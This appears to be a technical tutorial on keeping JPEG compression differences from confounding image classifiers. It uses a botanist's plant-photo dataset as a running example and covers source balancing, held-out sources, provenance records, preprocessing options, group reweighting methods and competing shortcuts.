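Here $\Omega(r)$ is the set of patterns at distance $r$ from the centre of the frequency map, where larger distances mean finer patterns. The method then groups X-rays whose profiles have a similar shape, even if the profiles differ in overall strength.

The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on images from CheXpert and three other collections. AUC varied more between the frequency groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, than between random groups with the same sizes and proportions of diseased patients. The classifiers' errors were therefore related to the X-rays' frequency content.

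Halimi and colleagues did not test whether compression caused these differences. A patient's build also affects the frequencies in an X-ray, and shrinking the images to a height of 224 pixels would have weakened any JPEG traces. An investigator can use the method to choose which images to examine, then compare their compression histories and recompress them.

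## How to collect and process images so that compression does not reveal the class

The botanist's tests showed that compression was confounded with species in her 1,000 photographs. Processing can weaken the traces that identify a source, but it cannot remove every difference between sources. She should therefore begin by collecting photographs so that the source no longer predicts the species.

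### Drawing every class from every source

The table compares her dataset with three alternatives.

| Dataset | A, site | A, archive | B, site | B, archive | Total | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Surplus photographs removed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| Missing photographs added | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Collected afresh | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |

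Someone who knew only a photograph's source could name the species correctly 90% of the time in the original dataset, but only half the time in the other three. The sources need not contribute equally. In the last row, the site supplies 60% of the photographs of each species, so knowing that a photograph came from the site does not help identify the species.

A balanced table covers only the sources she has listed. If the archive scanned its photographs of A in 2004 and those of B in 2019, it counts as two sources, like the hospital whose wards and emergency department used different scanners. She should tabulate the new files by class before training, as she did with the old ones.

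### When a class has only one source

If the only photographs of some species come from one site, a few new photographs of each species from elsewhere would help most, because they can also serve as test images.

Failing that, she can upload the archive's photographs to the site and download the processed copies. This applies any resizing and sharpening the site does, as well as its compression. Traces of the archive's own mild compression remain, but the site's much stronger compression hides most of them. Differences in content also remain, such as dried plants in the archive and living ones on the site.

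One class can sometimes be made from the other, as Guillaro and colleagues did when they generated fakes from real photographs, but the two may still differ in fine detail. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt photographs with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The rebuilt images had stronger high frequencies than the photographs, probably because JPEG had weakened those frequencies and the autoencoder restored them. One existing detector recognised 93% of the rebuilt images as fake, but far fewer once the researchers had removed some of the highest frequencies. Their method, dual data alignment (DDA), therefore copies the high-frequency DCT coefficients of each photograph into its rebuilt version and then blends the pixels of the two.

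If a botanist has photographs of some species only from a website and of others only from an archive, and can neither find new photographs nor reproduce the site's processing, she can train a separate classifier for each source. Each classifier then only has to distinguish species whose images were compressed the same way. Neither can separate a species on the site from its lookalike in the archive, and her data cannot show whether a combined classifier would do so from the plants or from the compression. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites the general result that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly and still make different predictions about which feature will keep predicting the label.

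### Holding out whole sources

The botanist should also reserve all images from at least one source for testing. That source has to contain every class, because if it contained only species A, a classifier that always predicted A would score 100%.

*A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* shows how much the choice of split can matter, although its data are gene activity measurements, not images. The researchers had data from 18 studies and set some studies aside for a final check. When they developed classifiers by splitting the remaining samples in the ordinary way, performance fell substantially on the studies set aside. The fall was much smaller when they left out one whole study at a time during development.

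One held-out source may be unusually easy or hard. *Evaluation of vision transformers and vision foundation models for sperm morphology analysis* left out each of three image collections in turn. The best network had an AUC of 0.928 on one collection, 0.844 on another and 0.654 on the third. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examine marks of the source in digital tissue slides in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*.

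### Keeping the originals and a record of changes

When the assistant re-saved the botanist's files, their headers lost all information about the earlier compression. This time she keeps every file exactly as she received it and works on copies. For each copy she keeps a record like this one:

| Event | What she records |
|---|---|
| Received from the site | Date, format, dimensions, quantisation tables, chroma subsampling |
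| Cropped | Position and size of the crop |
| Shrunk | Program, version, interpolation method, old and new dimensions |
| Saved as JPEG | Library, version, quality factor, chroma subsampling |

Rules for medical images require part of this information. According to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires a displayed radiological image to carry a message stating whether it was irreversibly compressed and at approximately what ratio. US rules on mammograms forbid irreversible compression for storage, transmission or final interpretation, though doctors may consult compressed images from earlier examinations.

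A compression ratio compares a file's size before and after compression, but does not identify the JPEG setting. *Determining optimal medical image compression* notes that the ratio at a given quality factor varies with the complexity of the image. Two hospitals could therefore both report a ratio of 10:1 and use different quantisation tables. The paper recommends reporting the quality factor instead, provided the software follows libjpeg's scale. Many programs do not, so it is safer to record the quantisation tables.

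Medical guidance on compression is also based on how it affects human viewers. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* defines "visually lossless" as meaning that a particular human observer cannot see a difference. In *Determining optimal medical image compression*, expert viewers could not reliably tell compressed images from originals at quality factors of 50 or higher, but some of the frozen encoders described earlier could distinguish settings well above 50. *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* describes British recommendations from 2008 and a Canadian standard from 2011 that give compression ratios for different kinds of examination. The Canadian ratios draw on a study with 100 readers, and the standard explicitly does not address computer-aided diagnosis. A hospital can therefore follow this guidance and still supply images with a compression confound.

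The file format does not guarantee that an image is free of JPEG compression either. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* offers its images both as JPEGs and in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which stores an image with its metadata, but the pixel data inside the DICOM files are also JPEG-encoded. The contributors did not record which devices took the pictures, so a researcher cannot balance the classes by device afterwards.

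### Comparing ways to process the images

If the botanist has to use a dataset that is already unbalanced, she can process the images to make the sources more alike. Each method removes some differences and leaves others:

| Method | What it equalises | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting files with the same quality factor | The most recent compression | Earlier compression, image size |
| Recompressing everything once | The most recent compression | Earlier compression, image size |
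| Random JPEG augmentation | Some of the difference in compression strength | Unequal shares of each strength, different numbers of compressions |
| Resizing | The final dimensions | Traces of the original size, coarse compression errors |
| Artefact removal or denoising | Some block edges, ringing or noise | Differences in lost detail, marks of the software |

**Selecting equal quality.** Grommelt and colleagues could select images of equal quality because most ImageNet photographs have a quality factor of 96. The botanist would have no photographs left to compare, since the site and the archive never use the same setting. Selection changes no pixels, but the header doesn't reveal whether a file was also compressed before it was last saved. Selection can also create a new correlation, for example if most of the quality-96 photographs of one species come from a single camera.

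**Recompressing everything once.** *Defake-o3 (2026)* describes a training set of 8,000 real and 8,000 generated images, all converted to high-quality JPEG to remove obvious format differences. This prevents a program from sorting the images by file type, but mild compression preserves the traces of earlier, stronger compression. Images that were already JPEGs have also now been compressed twice, and the rest only once.

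Compressing all the images more strongly reduces the traces of earlier compression but does not remove them. Suppose the botanist re-saves all her photographs at quality 25, a stronger compression than either source used, so that the step for $S_{00}$ is 32. The archive's earlier step of 1 left these coefficients almost unchanged, whereas the site's step of 20 had already moved them to multiples of 20. The table shows how wide a range of original coefficients ends up at each new value.

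| New value | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Site | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

After recompression, the site's coefficients of 20 and 40 both become 32, but only 160 becomes 160. (A coefficient of 80 is halfway between 64 and 96, so small pixel errors can round it to either.) The site's photographs therefore have an uneven coefficient histogram, even though every file now has the same quantisation table. This pattern is subtler than the original difference, and a network may not learn it, but a forensic program could find it.

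**Random JPEG augmentation.** Here the program compresses each training image at a randomly chosen setting every time the network receives it. Suppose the botanist chooses equally often between qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. The last compression then has the same distribution for both sources. The strongest compression an image has ever undergone does not:

| Strongest compression | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
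|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Archive | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Before augmentation, the two distributions did not overlap. Now they overlap by half, and a network that could detect the strongest setting would identify the source of 75% of the images instead of 100%. If she augmented only half of the images, it would identify the source of 87.5%. Grommelt and colleagues also object that random augmentation increases the overlap without equalising the distributions, and that it compresses some images for the second time and others for the first.

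She could restrict the random settings to qualities below 40, so the new compression was always the strongest. That would leave only the patterns of double compression, but every image would lose a lot of detail. Augmentation works much better when both classes start uncompressed, as in the bird experiment and the controlled test by Ricker and colleagues.

Augmentation also prepares a classifier only for the kinds of processing it includes. Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors on images compressed with WebP, another image format, and three reacted more strongly to WebP than to JPEG. They suspect that the detectors were not trained on WebP images.

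Resizing every image to 224×224 pixels shrinks larger images more than smaller ones. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this by matching the image sizes first, but they warn about cropping. If one source supplies larger pictures, the same crop covers less of the scene, so objects from that source look bigger.

**Artefact removal.** *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* tested programs that try to restore compressed images before classification. Such a program could also be trained so that a classifier gave nearly the same outputs for the restored image as for the original, which recovered much of the accuracy lost to strong compression. The method was meant to help a classifier cope with damaged images, and the paper suggests skipping restoration for uncompressed files. In a dataset with a compression confound, that would leave restored images in one class and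 untouched ones in the other. Even if the botanist restored every image, the program would invent more detail for the site's photographs than for the archive's. A denoising program has the same problem because it removes different amounts from different sources. It can also remove fine leaf hairs.

Because she knows the site's settings, she can still match the two sources most closely by putting the archive's photographs through the same compression steps as the site's.

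### Changing the training instead of the images

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes methods that leave the correlation in the data and try to stop the model from learning it. In one of them, a second classifier learns to predict an image's source from the main network's vectors, and the main network is penalised whenever the prediction is correct. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias (2026)* uses adversarial training to keep detectors of generated images from depending on particular generators or subjects, and reports better results on unfamiliar generators and subjects.

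Such a penalty can harm the botanist's network, because it would also penalise the network for recognising the plants, which alone predict most of the sources. She should therefore apply it separately within each species. This cannot help with a species whose photographs all come from one source, because there is no second source to compare.

Other methods change how much each image counts. They divide the data into *groups*, here the four combinations of species and source.

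| Method | How it works | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reweighting | Gives every group the same total weight | The group of every training image |
| GroupDRO | Concentrates training on the group with the highest loss | The group of every training image |
| DFR | Retrains only the last layer on balanced data | The groups in a smaller set of images |
| JTT | Trains a first network briefly, then gives more weight to the images it got wrong | The groups of the validation images, used to choose settings |

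Group labels often take a lot of work because someone has to look at every image. Labelling images by compression is easier, since a program can read the quantisation tables or estimate the earlier compression.

Reweighting cannot replace missing photographs. To balance her groups, the botanist would have to give each of her 100 rare photographs nine times the weight of each of the other 900. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each photograph, gives 360, so her 1,000 photographs would be about as informative as 360 with equal weights. If a group has no photographs, reweighting cannot balance it at all.

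Alavi encountered this limit in a test with photographs of cats and dogs. Each of four planted cues, such as a coloured tint or a border, matched the label in 95% of the training images, so almost no training images had all four cues mismatched with the label. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.2% with JTT, 34.4% with GroupDRO and 43.6% with DFR. When each cue appeared at random in the training images, it was 70.9%.

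### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Image sources usually differ in more than one way. In 2023, Li and colleagues showed that methods for removing one shortcut can make a classifier do worse on another. Their dataset shows city and country cars with different backgrounds and added objects, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and the object matches the type of car as often as the background does. The table shows accuracy on images with the same correlations as the training data, and the drop in percentage points when one or both cues did not match the type of car.

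| Training | Same correlations | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background known | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object known | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both known | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

When GroupDRO was given labels only for the background, the drop in accuracy from a wrong object more than doubled. With JTT, which had no labels for the cues in its training images, the cue that caused the larger drop depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the data, accuracy fell 8.1 points with a wrong background and 13.3 with a wrong object. After two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points. Li and colleagues explain that the network learned the backgrounds first, so its mistakes after brief training mainly exposed that cue.

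The researchers had more success when they trained several final layers on the same network, each with images altered in a different way, and used another classifier to weight each layer's output. The three losses then fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. This method needs no labels for the cues in each image, but the researchers have to know which cues to alter.

Alavi offers a simple explanation for part of the effect, which the earlier example with two species can illustrate. Add image size as a third independent cue, as reliable as compression. The logarithmic weights are then 2.20 for compression, 2.20 for size and 1.73 for the leaves. For photographs whose leaves point to the right species, the classifier's log-odds for that species are:

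| Compression | Size | Nothing matched | Compression matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.13 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.73 | −0.46 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.73 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2.66 | −0.46 | 1.73 |

At first the classifier is right about the photographs in the second row, because compression cancels the misleading size. Once the botanist has matched compression, size outweighs the leaves and the classifier gets these photographs wrong. It gives size the same weight as before, but compression no longer offsets it. The worst group still improves, from −2.66 to −0.46, and Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

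Real networks behaved similarly in Alavi's tests on bird photographs with a misleading background and a watermark. Correcting only for the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where just the watermark was wrong, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

If cues compete, removing one may also make a network rely more on the other. *MiMu (2025)* found that networks trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut relied less on the background than networks trained with the background shortcut alone.

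None of these experiments tested compression and size together. Grommelt and colleagues measured their detectors' dependence on size only after matching compression, so their results show that the size shortcut remained, but not whether it had grown. Zhou and Wang's audit also suggests that matching compression leaves differences in size. The unusual rise in AUC for BigGAN's small images under strong compression also occurred with VGG-16, from 0.934 to 0.984, even after re-encoding. The botanist should therefore match both compression and size, and report accuracy for each combination of the two.

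### Lost detail, fewer images and forensic evidence

Nobody can restore the detail that the site's compression removed, so matching usually means degrading the better images. If the leaf hairs that distinguish A from B are visible only in the archive's photographs, the matched images may not contain enough information to tell the species apart. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* notes that training on compressed images can also make a classifier worse on clean ones. The botanist therefore has to consider which photographs people will give her classifier. If those will all be clean, collecting more clean photographs makes more sense than compressing everything.

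Discarding images can be just as harmful. In the experiment with city and country cars, the rarest combination of cues made up 0.25% of the training images. When Li and colleagues reduced every group to the same size, wrong cues caused only small losses, but accuracy on images with the original correlations fell to 71.1%. GroupDRO kept all the images and reached 91.6%. Some loss is unavoidable, since a classifier that ignores a useful correlation loses the correct answers it provided, but most of the difference between these two methods probably comes from the discarded images.

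In image forensics, recompressing everything would weaken the traces the classifier is supposed to learn, because compression is itself evidence. Artefact removal is no substitute. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* tested two detectors of GAN-generated images, and one did no better than guessing even at JPEG quality 90. Further training on compressed images helped both detectors considerably, but artefact removal helped little or not at all.

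A forensic dataset should therefore keep its variety of compression histories but give every class the same mixture. If the task is to detect regions pasted in from other files, for example, the researcher can start with uncompressed photographs, make an altered copy of each, and put both versions through the same sequences of crops and saves. The classifier can then still use differences in compression between the pasted region and its surroundings, but it can't use the file's overall quality to tell whether the image was altered.
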